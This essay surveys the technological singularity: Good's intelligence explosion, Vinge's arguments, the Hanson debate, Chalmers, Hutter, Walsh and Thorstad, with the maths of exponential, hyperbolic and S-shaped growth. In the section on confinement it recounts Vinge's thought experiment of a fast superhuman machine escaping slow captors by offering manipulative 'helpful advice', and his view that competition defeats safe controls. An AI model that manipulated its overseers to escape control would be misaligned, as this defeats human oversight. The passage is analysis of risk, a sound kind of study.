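# The technological singularity: whether it is a coherent event, and what autonomous and exponential research would mean

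## What the word singularity means and how growth curves differ

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people make progress that is too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. Writers have argued about it since the mid-twentieth century, for decades mostly outside universities, and they disagree about what the word means. Some mean a general acceleration of technology. Others mean a process in which machines design better machines, and the strictest usage requires some quantity to become infinite. Evidence for one of these can be irrelevant to another, so it helps to separate the meanings before asking whether a singularity will happen.

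The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, because its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density.

### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through one sentence about the mathematician John von Neumann. After von Neumann's death, Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of 25 years and a fellow mathematician, wrote the memoir *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

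Von Neumann's remark concerned ordinary technical progress and did not mention thinking machines or superhuman intelligence. Vinge (1993) tied the word "singularity" to greater-than-human intelligence in *Technological Singularity*, but he concedes there that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of "normal progress".

The remark is also second-hand. Ulam summarised a conversation rather than quoting von Neumann, and in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said that he had written the first draft in haste. The exact wording is therefore weak evidence of what von Neumann said. Still, both men knew "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function does not settle towards any value, finite or infinite. If von Neumann meant it technically, he had in mind something closer to unpredictability than to runaway growth.

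Elsewhere, von Neumann came close to the idea of machines that build better machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes his 1949 lectures on automata. Von Neumann held that when automata build other automata, the process degenerates below a critical level of complexity but can become "explosive" above it, with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Ulam's sentence does not connect this idea with the singularity.

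### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good turned the thought into an argument about intelligence. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. His argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
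2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) and *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), two of the most useful academic treatments, both end their quotation of Good just before the condition in the last step. The shortened passage reads as a promise that human inventors can retire, but Good made this depend on a machine that will explain how people can control it, and his premises give no reason to expect such a machine. He had seen the difficulty by 1959, when he wrote, in a passage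 that lukeprog reproduces, that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

It does depend on repetition, with one machine designing a second, the second designing a third, and so on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that Good left this implicit. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. The philosopher Chalmers fills in the reasoning. Suppose that people design the first machine more intelligent than they are. Since it is the better designer, it can design something better than the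 best machine people can design, and so something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of doing, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows, and at some point it reaches superintelligence, meaning a system that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work.

Put this way, the argument rests on several assumptions that a critic can challenge. It assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, which Chalmers grants only as a simplification. It also assumes that machines will exercise their capacities. Chalmers therefore adds the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation, or a deliberate decision to prevent the process. Finally, it assumes that a better design always exists to be found, which would be false if there were a ceiling on intelligence.

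Even if each machine improves on the one before it, Good's premises do not establish that the gains stay large, and still less that they arrive quickly. If the successive gains were 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, the machines would keep improving forever, as the argument requires, but none would ever be as much as 22 per cent better than the first. Whether the gains stay large and arrive quickly depends on how hard each further improvement is to find, a condition that mathematical models of self-sustaining acceleration try to state.

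### Three senses of the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the existing uses of "singularity" into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and most later writers have found the division useful.

- **Accelerating change.** Technology helps to produce further technology, so the pace of change rises and the recent past is a poor guide to the near future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates dates from historical trends, is its best-known advocate.
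- **Intelligence explosion.** This is Good's process, in which greater intelligence produces still greater intelligence. Authors differ on whether it must be unbounded.
- **A limit to prediction.** People cannot work out what minds much cleverer than their own would do, so forecasting fails once such minds exist. This is Vinge's sense, and here the black hole is the natural comparison: Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, likens the arrival of superintelligence to an event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing.

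Von Neumann's remark fits the first of these senses and perhaps the last, but it contains no intelligence explosion.

Sandberg collected nine meanings of "singularity", some of which need no artificial intelligence. One is a crisis that occurs when society becomes too complex and interconnected to remain stable. Another is the moment when technical growth starts to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what most people have in mind. The ninth is progress that becomes infinite at a finite date, though Sandberg adds that few people, if any, think this plausible. He complains, fairly, that critics have assumed, because of the word, that every singularity involves a mathematical infinity, and so have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical. Chalmers avoids this problem by reserving the "core sense" for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

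### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

The infinity still needs explaining, because people routinely call any fast growth "exponential", and exponential growth never gets there.

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate is constant, so the doubling time stays the same. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 1,024 after 20 years, a little over a million after 40 years, and about a quadrillion after a century. It is still finite at every date. The curve also has no special moment, because the quantity doubles every two years throughout. The point where the curve seems to bend sharply upwards on an ordinary chart depends on the scale of the axes.

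Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that the first takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. This sum stays below four however many terms one adds, but comes as close to four as one likes, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After t years the quantity is 4/(4 − t). This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with size. The four-year mark is a finite-time singularity, a date at which the formula gives an infinite value. The quantity passes 1,024 about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, whereas the exponential took 20 years to reach it.

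Chalmers takes the example from an early essay by Yudkowsky, which gives this mechanism. Suppose doubling computer speed always takes two years of design work, as the designers experience it. If the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the next two years of work take half as much calendar time.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already put a version of this into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the human community of computer scientists halves the cost of computing every four years, and that adding an artificial community of the same size would shorten the halving time to two years. As computing became cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial researchers, who would cut the cost faster still. On his figures, once 100 million dollars would buy the equivalent of the whole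 community, spending ten million a year would lead to what he called the "infinity point" in about 11 years. He did not believe in the infinity, noting that such a result in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. But he did expect an artificial community at least a hundred times larger than the human one had been.

In both cases, growth reaches infinity at a finite date because each step takes less time than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that, in general, growth can do this only if the time needed for one trip around the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. That condition is demanding, since in the doubling example the formula allows less than a second for the work by the 27th doubling. If any part of the work has a minimum duration, such as manufacturing a chip or waiting for an experiment, growth will stop following the hyperbola well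 before its final date.

A quantity can also grow faster than exponentially without heading for a singularity. In double exponential growth, for example, the quantity's logarithm grows exponentially. Its percentage growth rate rises without limit, but its value is finite at every date.

The S-curve, or logistic growth, has a ceiling. The percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used up, so growth looks exponential at first, is steepest halfway to the ceiling, and then levels off. Sandberg suggests that knowledge could follow such a curve if nature contains only a finite number of useful facts, because each discovery would make the remaining ones harder to find. The table compares an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 to the two other examples, with all three starting at 1.

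| Years | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | no finite value |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | – |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | – |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | – |

After ten years and a 31-fold increase, the S-curve is only about 3 per cent below the exponential, which is less than the error in most real measurements of technology. After 20 years it has reached only half the exponential's value, and after 30 it has nearly stopped growing. The early figures also contain almost no information about the ceiling, because raising it from a thousand to a million would change the value at year ten only from 31 to 32. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the growth will continue.

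The early part of a growth curve still matters even if growth has a ceiling. Hyperbolic growth can also level off, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a hyperbola could describe an intelligence explosion well over a very large range of capabilities before reaching some limit. Such growth would cause real upheaval without ever becoming infinite.

The shape of a growth curve depends on what one measures. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of computer chess. Over more than 30 years, the computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially, while their Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose nearly linearly. But a lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 per cent, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in odds.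 Both scales are valid, and a claim that intelligence or science will "grow exponentially" has no definite meaning unless the quantity is specified.

Is the singularity one event, which a historian could in principle date, or several changes that need not happen together? For research to be autonomous, how much of the work, from choosing a question to checking the answer, would machines have to do without human decisions in between? And for research to be exponential, what would have to keep doubling?

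## Vinge's argument from greater-than-human intelligence

Vernor Vinge gave the word "singularity" its best-known technological sense. In his version, the change begins with the creation of a mind more intelligent than any human, which sounds like an event. Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction. In January 1983 he published an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* identifies it as the first use of the term in its current sense. In the piece, Vinge compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

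The comparison described a practical difficulty for novelists. Vinge thought "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, were running into an opaque wall. They had once been able to place unimaginable beings millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations led to such beings quite soon. A writer cannot describe the plans of a character much cleverer than the writer.

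### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, set out the full argument for a NASA symposium. He did not number his premises, but they are roughly as follows:

1. Technology will soon create minds more intelligent than human ones, by at least one of several routes.
2. When such minds drive progress, it will go much faster.
3. Part of that progress will be the creation of still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale.
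4. Developments that people had placed a million years away will therefore probably arrive in the twenty-first century.
5. At that point the models that people use to foresee the future stop working.

The self-improvement step in the middle of Vinge's argument is Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge quoted Good's description of it, including the condition that the machine be docile, and added the conclusion about foresight himself.

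Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but he also said that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so all three could fail together if hardware stalled.

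Vinge thought the interface route, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than pure AI, since the hardest design problems are already solved in people. He guessed that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. If he was right, it is hard to say what the first day of superhuman intelligence would look like on this route.

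Vinge nevertheless predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. To tie the prediction to fixed dates, he added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but as of December 2026 the wider window has four years left. It is less clear what would fulfil the prediction. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A system that beats experts in some fields and fails in others would not meet that description. The 1993 essay has no requirement this strict.

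Vinge's dates rested mainly on the hardware trend, and he reported wide disagreement about how much computing power would match the human brain. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted an estimate of ten to forty years until parity. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, and that computers might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes 20 years and a factor of ten billion takes about 66, which would put parity near 2058. Hardware parity would not be enough, because Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software. His dates were a reasonable guess in the middle of a very wide range.

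### The analogy with evolution

Vinge argued that superhuman minds would speed up progress, much as human minds had already outpaced natural selection. Natural selection tests a design by whether the animal survives, so each trial takes a lifetime. A person can imagine the results of a plan and drop a bad one the same afternoon. Vinge reckoned that this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than brains would outpace people in turn.

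In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. He published the 13 responses, with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and opened a two-week debate on the Extropians email list. In *Singularity* (1998), part of that debate, Hanson read Vinge's analogy as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors that do the thinking, and he gave two reasons to doubt it. Progress accelerated greatly in the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, although brains ran no faster. Computers then became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but progress, at least as economists measure it, did not speed up much.

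Hal Finney, another participant, answered that computers might still have been doing too little of the world's thinking to matter. Hanson agreed that this was possible but replied that if computing power kept growing at its existing rate and came to dominate the economy, output might double about every two years. That would be astonishingly fast by historical standards, but it would still be ordinary exponential growth, and slower than the transition Vinge had in mind.

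Hanson added in his own commentary that cheaper or faster thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, which causes a single jump in output but not necessarily faster growth from then on. The philosopher Max More pointed out that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and institutions. He expected a surge in progress over years or decades.

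These objections seriously weaken the speed claim, but part of the analogy still holds. Testing an idea in a model is faster than testing it in the world if the model is accurate. Much research lacks such a model; a chemist who could already simulate a reaction reliably would have little need to run it. Faster minds would therefore probably help enormously in mathematics and much less in a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, so the analogy doesn't give an overall rate of progress.

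Vinge's replies suggest that he could accept this. He reduced his position to two claims: that technology may plausibly create superhuman intelligence if progress continues for a few more years, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither claim is about speed, which he now described as a plausible side effect. He also said repeatedly that he did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

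### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Very fast technical progress without it would not qualify, because human minds would become the bottleneck. Without better minds, he wrote in 1993, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised nanotechnology, here meaning machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, Vinge agreed that it would not bring about a singularity without superintelligence, because the tools and design problems would become too complex for people and progress as a whole would level off. In 2007 he cited a half-joking "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights nobody is having grows exponentially, so understanding can fall further behind even as databases keep doubling in size.

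Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhumanity. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-like mind that runs faster, while *strong superhumanity* is a different and more capable kind of mind. He illustrated the difference with a dog. Even if its mind ran at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, it would probably never arrive at a human insight unless someone rewired it first.

The two kinds of superhuman mind would defeat human foresight for different reasons. People could in principle follow a weakly superhuman mind's reasoning afterwards, but it would finish before they caught up. A strongly superhuman mind might have thoughts that people could not follow at any speed. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind, and he thought the best guesses would come from considering the strong kind. He suggested that such minds might exchange information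 far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem.

The argument from speed, however, supports only weak superhumanity. The argument for strong superhumanity also needs the premise that fast human-like minds would discover how to build better ones. Max More doubted that they would do so quickly, since the world already contains a great many human-level minds and they have not yet managed it. Running such minds faster would allow more attempts, which would help but would not guarantee the discovery.

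### Competition, confinement and extinction

Vinge held that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else makes it first. This is a strong argument against a ban by one country. Vinge extended it to a world in which every government understands and fears the threat, but it is weaker there, because shared fear also gives governments a reason to agree on a ban and enforce it together. He gave no separate reason why such an agreement must fail.

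Vinge was just as pessimistic about controlling a superhuman machine. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines physically or binding them with rules, and using only their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the captors would feel like almost two years to the prisoner, who would sooner or later think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

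Vinge wrote that if nobody can prevent or confine the singularity, the outcome might be "pretty bad". He listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility and doubted that it was the most frightening. People keep animals for many purposes, and he suggested that superhuman minds might likewise keep minds of roughly human ability as components of larger systems, some of them only to process signals. This analogy does not establish how likely any of these outcomes is. If his premises hold, though, the outcome would no longer depend mainly on what people want.

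Vinge was not entirely fatalistic. He wrote that people are the initiators and that the initial conditions might make a difference, since even the largest avalanche starts with small things. By 2005, he had come to put most weight on the pace of the transition (Vinge 2005, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*). A hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, and he found it very difficult to be optimistic about that. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree about when it had begun and ended, but he saw many reasons for hope in it. Vinge admitted that he felt the pull of Yudkowsky's 1998 contribution, which presented the singularity as both good and nearly inevitable, but he observed that many successful ideologies have paired those two claims, whether or not they were true.

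### Signs that it is not coming

Unlike most advocates, Vinge described what it would look like if the singularity failed to happen. In his 1993 scenario, hardware improvement levels off in the early 2000s because designers cannot automate the growing complexity of their own work. People would have very powerful machines in what would look like a golden age, but nothing would ever "wake up", and progress would end.

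In his 1998 replies, Vinge presented the software version as a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, maximum effectiveness rises by one fixed step in the same period. After 20 years, the hardware is 1,024 times as powerful, but maximum effectiveness has risen by only ten steps. Vinge conceded that he had not said how to measure effectiveness. This is a serious gap because slow progress on one scale can be exponential on another, as with chess ratings.

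The 2007 talk described this scenario in detail as an "Age of Failed Dreams". Ever larger software projects fail so badly that their sponsors have to abandon them. Demand for advanced chips falls because nobody can exploit them, so manufacturers slow down before reaching any physical barrier, and basic research that needs better computers stagnates too. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts are asking what happened to the singularity. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, had pictured programmers in such a world choosing between software archaeology and reinventing the wheel.

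Vinge sketched three long-term futures without a singularity: a return to the threat of all-out nuclear war, a peaceful golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He thought the cycles were much more plausible than the golden age, but he still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

Vinge also named signs that would count in favour of a singularity. One was a move away from deterministic software engineering towards methods that resemble biology, with results that engineers cannot fully predict. Current AI systems fit this description well, since engineers train neural networks on examples instead of writing out each step. By his own test this supports his view, although a style of engineering is only indirect evidence about superhuman minds. He also listed lasting technological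 unemployment and research organisations that no longer have a shortage of scientists and engineers. The latter is close to what autonomous research would mean in practice, and hiring records could show whether it is happening.

### Whether the future would be unknowable

Vinge's conclusion in its strongest form, recorded by Elon University, is that things are "completely unknowable" once machines surpass people. In 2007 he said that later events are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. Several contributors to Hanson's collection thought this conclusion plainly too strong and gave examples of things one could still predict.

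The physicist Michael Nielsen began by defining prediction as giving some outcomes a higher probability than others, which doesn't require certainty. Physics already rules out many outcomes. If signals cannot travel faster than light, a superhuman mind cannot send them faster either. Computer scientists have also proved that no efficient algorithm can solve some problems.

Economics and selection might narrow the possibilities further. Bostrom argued that if many independent agents compete, economic rationality should make parts of their behaviour predictable. Similarly, where minds vary, copy themselves and compete for resources, the kinds that gather resources and copy themselves most effectively will make up a growing share of the population. We can conclude this without understanding how the minds think. But the conclusion requires lasting competition, and Bostrom suspected that there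 might be no competitors. A single dominant agent would be under much less selection pressure. In that case, he proposed looking at the values its makers gave it, which works only if they make no serious mistake in building it.

Finney illustrated the comparison with lower animals using a butterfly, which has no idea what a human being is but treats large moving animals as threats. For the butterfly's purposes, this is a fairly good model of people. Humans might similarly predict a few simple things about superhuman minds but miss nearly everything that mattered to those minds. Hanson doubted that the comparison holds, because goldfish fail to understand people when they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans have a general language and can reason about minds unlike their own. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He kept his intuition that superhumans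 would be unknowable, but said he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman is not much deeper than a person and draws on extraordinarily good intuition.

Hanson concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that they now disagreed only about timing. Most people would accept that descendants a billion years away are hard to imagine, but Vinge placed a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson found no analysis that supported this. Hanson's conclusion seems right. Vinge's argument still supports the weaker claim that forecasts would become much less reliable, especially about what superhuman minds want and invent.

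Vinge's claim that the future after superintelligence is unpredictable also seems to be a claim about the forecaster. He gave no reason to think that this future is unpredictable for every observer, as the moment when a particular radioactive atom decays may be. A superhuman mind might forecast it quite well. In the list debate, he agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, which moves as the observer moves. He still preferred "singularity", partly because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and partly because the person who crossed over might not be the same person in any useful sense. As an analogy, he noted that when an embryo becomes a child, nobody describes the change as the embryo seeing a little further.

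Milder limits on prediction are common. A message headed *Re: The Singularity* points out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, nor people in 1898 predict 1998. Michael Lorrey, another participant, concluded that the singularity is always in the future and that nobody will ever reach it. A contributor who signed himself den Otter, in a reply that Legg (1998) reproduced, objected that this depends on the definition. If the singularity is the emergence of superintelligence, it happens at a fixed time for every observer. Vinge's two claims are therefore separate. The creation of a superhuman mind could have a date, at least if people agree on what counts as one, while the loss of foresight would come at different times for different forecasters and questions.

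## Whether the definitions describe a single event

A forecast that the singularity will arrive in some particular year makes sense only if the singularity is the kind of thing that can have a date. Four tests help to decide whether a definition picks out such an event:

1. It names a quantity that changes, such as machine intelligence, computing speed or the output of research.
2. It states a threshold that the quantity crosses, or a change from one kind of growth to another.
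3. The date is the same for every observer and on every reasonable scale of measurement.
4. People can establish afterwards that it happened.

The moment when the world's population passed eight billion meets all four tests, apart from errors in the census. Vinge's limit to prediction fails the test on the date, because different forecasters become unable to predict the future at different times. Something may still happen even if a definition fails a test, but two people who give different dates for it may agree completely about the future.

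### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

From 2009, Eden and his colleagues organised conferences and a book on the singularity. They found that authors disagreed about its causes, its timescale, and even whether it was an event or a period, which made them wonder whether the notion was coherent. They concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of the century include an accelerating quantity, the emergence of superintelligence, and a discontinuity in human history.

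This definition works better as a description of the literature than as a definition of an event. The accelerating quantity varies from author to author. Good wrote about intelligence, Kurzweil about computations per second for a fixed sum of money, Hanson about economic growth, and the physicist Eric Chaisson about the energy flowing through each gram of a system. These need not accelerate together, since, as Hanson pointed out, computers can get faster while the economy grows slowly. The length of the discontinuity is also loosely defined, as Eden allows it to last a few hours or several decades. He also warns that the word "singularity" covers two different scenarios, which could happen independently: machines becoming superintelligent, and people becoming superintelligent by merging with their technology.

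Chaisson accepts acceleration and the emergence of superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier appearances of complex systems. He and a believer in the singularity could agree on every growth curve, and on the day the first superintelligent machine was switched on, and still disagree about whether a singularity had occurred. A discontinuity in this sense is a judgement of historical importance, which no measurement would settle. If any part of the three-part definition can supply a date, it is the arrival of superintelligence.

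### From human-level AI to far greater AI

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, though he thinks years would be a reasonable guess for the later two steps. In a later reply to critics, he defines the singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

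The definition of AI+ is fairly robust because it sets a threshold on a quantity. Changing the scale on which the quantity is measured can change the shape of a growth curve, but it does not change the date when a threshold is crossed. If a machine overtakes the cleverest human on some measure of intelligence, it does so at the same moment on the logarithm of that measure, or on its square.

The definition of AI++ depends more on the scale used to measure intelligence, because "as far beyond" compares distances, and distances change with the scale. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the cleverest human 100. Superintelligence then begins at 199 if distance is measured by differences, and at 10,000 if it is measured by ratios. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.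 He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements, and suggests defining superintelligence as some multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred. If each machine were 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, reaching that level would take 49 generations.

There may also be no sharp line between systems that count as AI+ and systems that don't. Chalmers replies that the argument can start from any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. That is enough for the inference, which needs only a first member of the series, but it leaves the date of AI+'s arrival vague.

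A deeper worry is that intelligence may not be one thing. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need it to be. It needs only a self-amplifying capacity, meaning one whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to build systems that have it. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. A second capacity that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, then explodes too if it rises along with the first. This version of the argument is more secure than the original, but it no longer implies a single event. Programming ability could explode ten years before ability in experimental biology does, and wisdom might never follow. Chalmers thinks scientific ability is more likely than happiness to rise along with the self-amplifying capacity. But scientific ability itself includes many capacities, and there is no obvious reason why they should all take off in the same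 year.

### Infinite intelligence in finite time

The strictest definition comes from *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012), which defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and an "intelligence singularity" as infinite intelligence in finite time. This definition has no vague borderline, because a growth formula of this kind fixes an exact date. But Hutter and Chalmers both expect the laws of physics to prevent such an event, so the most precisely defined singularity is also the least likely. No one could confirm in advance that it was coming, because every measurement before the date would be finite and would also fit a curve that levels off later.

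Whether intelligence becomes infinite can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence at time t is t, with perfect play at 1. It improves steadily, reaches perfection and stops. If someone instead measures the program by 1/(1 − I), where I is its original score, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the measure goes to infinity at perfect play, though the program's games are identical. Hutter finds the original scale more natural because the last thousandth of improvement is small, but he adds that a tiny edge might decide everything among nearly perfect competitors. The general measure of intelligence he favours averages an agent's expected performance over all possible problems and runs from zero to one, so intelligence on that scale can never become infinite, however capable machines become.

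Hutter also asks who would notice an explosion of speed or an explosion of intelligence, which Chalmers had pointed out are logically independent. He works out what each would look like inside a simulated society running on ever faster computers. If the extra computing power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings together, they notice nothing unless they can look out at the real world, which appears to slow down. If the extra power is used to run more inhabitants, the society may invent things faster, but no individual becomes cleverer. The inhabitants get more thinking done per observation only if their minds speed up relative to their surroundings, and even then there may be a limit to what anyone can do with so little information.

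At first, people outside would record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually, Hutter argues, they would see only noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. They might still detect a massive transformation of matter, but he doubts they would connect it with intelligence. He wonders whether an explosion that neither insiders nor outsiders experience has really happened.

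That makes the limit hard to observe, but it is much less of a problem for lower thresholds. Someone with a clock outside the simulation would notice the change of speed at once. Long before the noise stage, people could check a proof or test a drug without understanding how a machine had found it, and that would be enough to establish that machines had overtaken them in that field.

### Exponential growth and the choice of scale

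Many advocates predict only exponential growth, not an infinity. The computer scientist Ed Felten objects in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that exponential growth never produces a literal singularity. A bank account that earns 1 per cent a year and computing capacity that doubles every 18 months both grow exponentially, only at different rates.

Felten went further and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on the post that the human population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, later by 0.01, then by 0.1 and then by 1. He agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising forever, but thought that if they rose very much, perhaps to 10 or 100 per cent a year, most people would call that a singularity. Christiano is right about the history, but his reply also changes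 the definition to a threshold on the economy's growth rate, which statisticians could check and which does not require anything to become infinite.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes Felten's point by comparing 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1, with 2 to the power t, which is finite at every t. He also objects that the apparent explosion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A machine whose intelligence doubles every year might score 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, but the base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. No year stands out on the logarithmic scale, because the score rises by the same amount every year.

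The objection counts heavily against any definition that relies on exponential growth in intelligence, because nobody has shown that the ordinary scale is right and the logarithmic scale wrong. It is weaker against the strict definition, because the natural logarithm of 1/(1 − t) also goes to infinity at t = 1, though more slowly, reaching 2.3 at t = 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. Removing that infinity takes a more drastic rescaling, such as replacing the original score x with 1 − 1/x, which turns the hyperbola into a straight line that ends at 1, the reverse of Hutter's chess example. A suitable rescaling can therefore make any growth curve look unremarkable. This hardly matters for money, time or the number of machines, because those quantities have natural units and people care about the amounts, but intelligence has no unit that everyone accepts.

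Walsh calls these points quibbles and does not rest his case on them. He supposes for the sake of argument that a reasonable scale exists, and takes the singularity to be the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially. He questions the claim that growth takes off once machines pass human intelligence, because human intelligence varies widely and writers rarely say whether they mean the average person or the smartest who ever lived. He also distinguishes getting better at a task from getting better at learning, and observed in 2016 that deep learning had improved speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. The distinction still holds, but the example is dated because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research.

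Walsh expected machines with superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he denied that there would be a singularity because he did not expect runaway growth. For Vinge, the arrival of such machines would have been the singularity, so the same event could meet his definition and not Walsh's.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Even with an agreed quantity and threshold, growth might not reach the threshold. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

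Exponential growth would often be too slow to produce a singularity. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it would take 20. Most defenders have therefore assumed hyperbolic growth. In a Bostrom model that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he doubts that such evidence exists.

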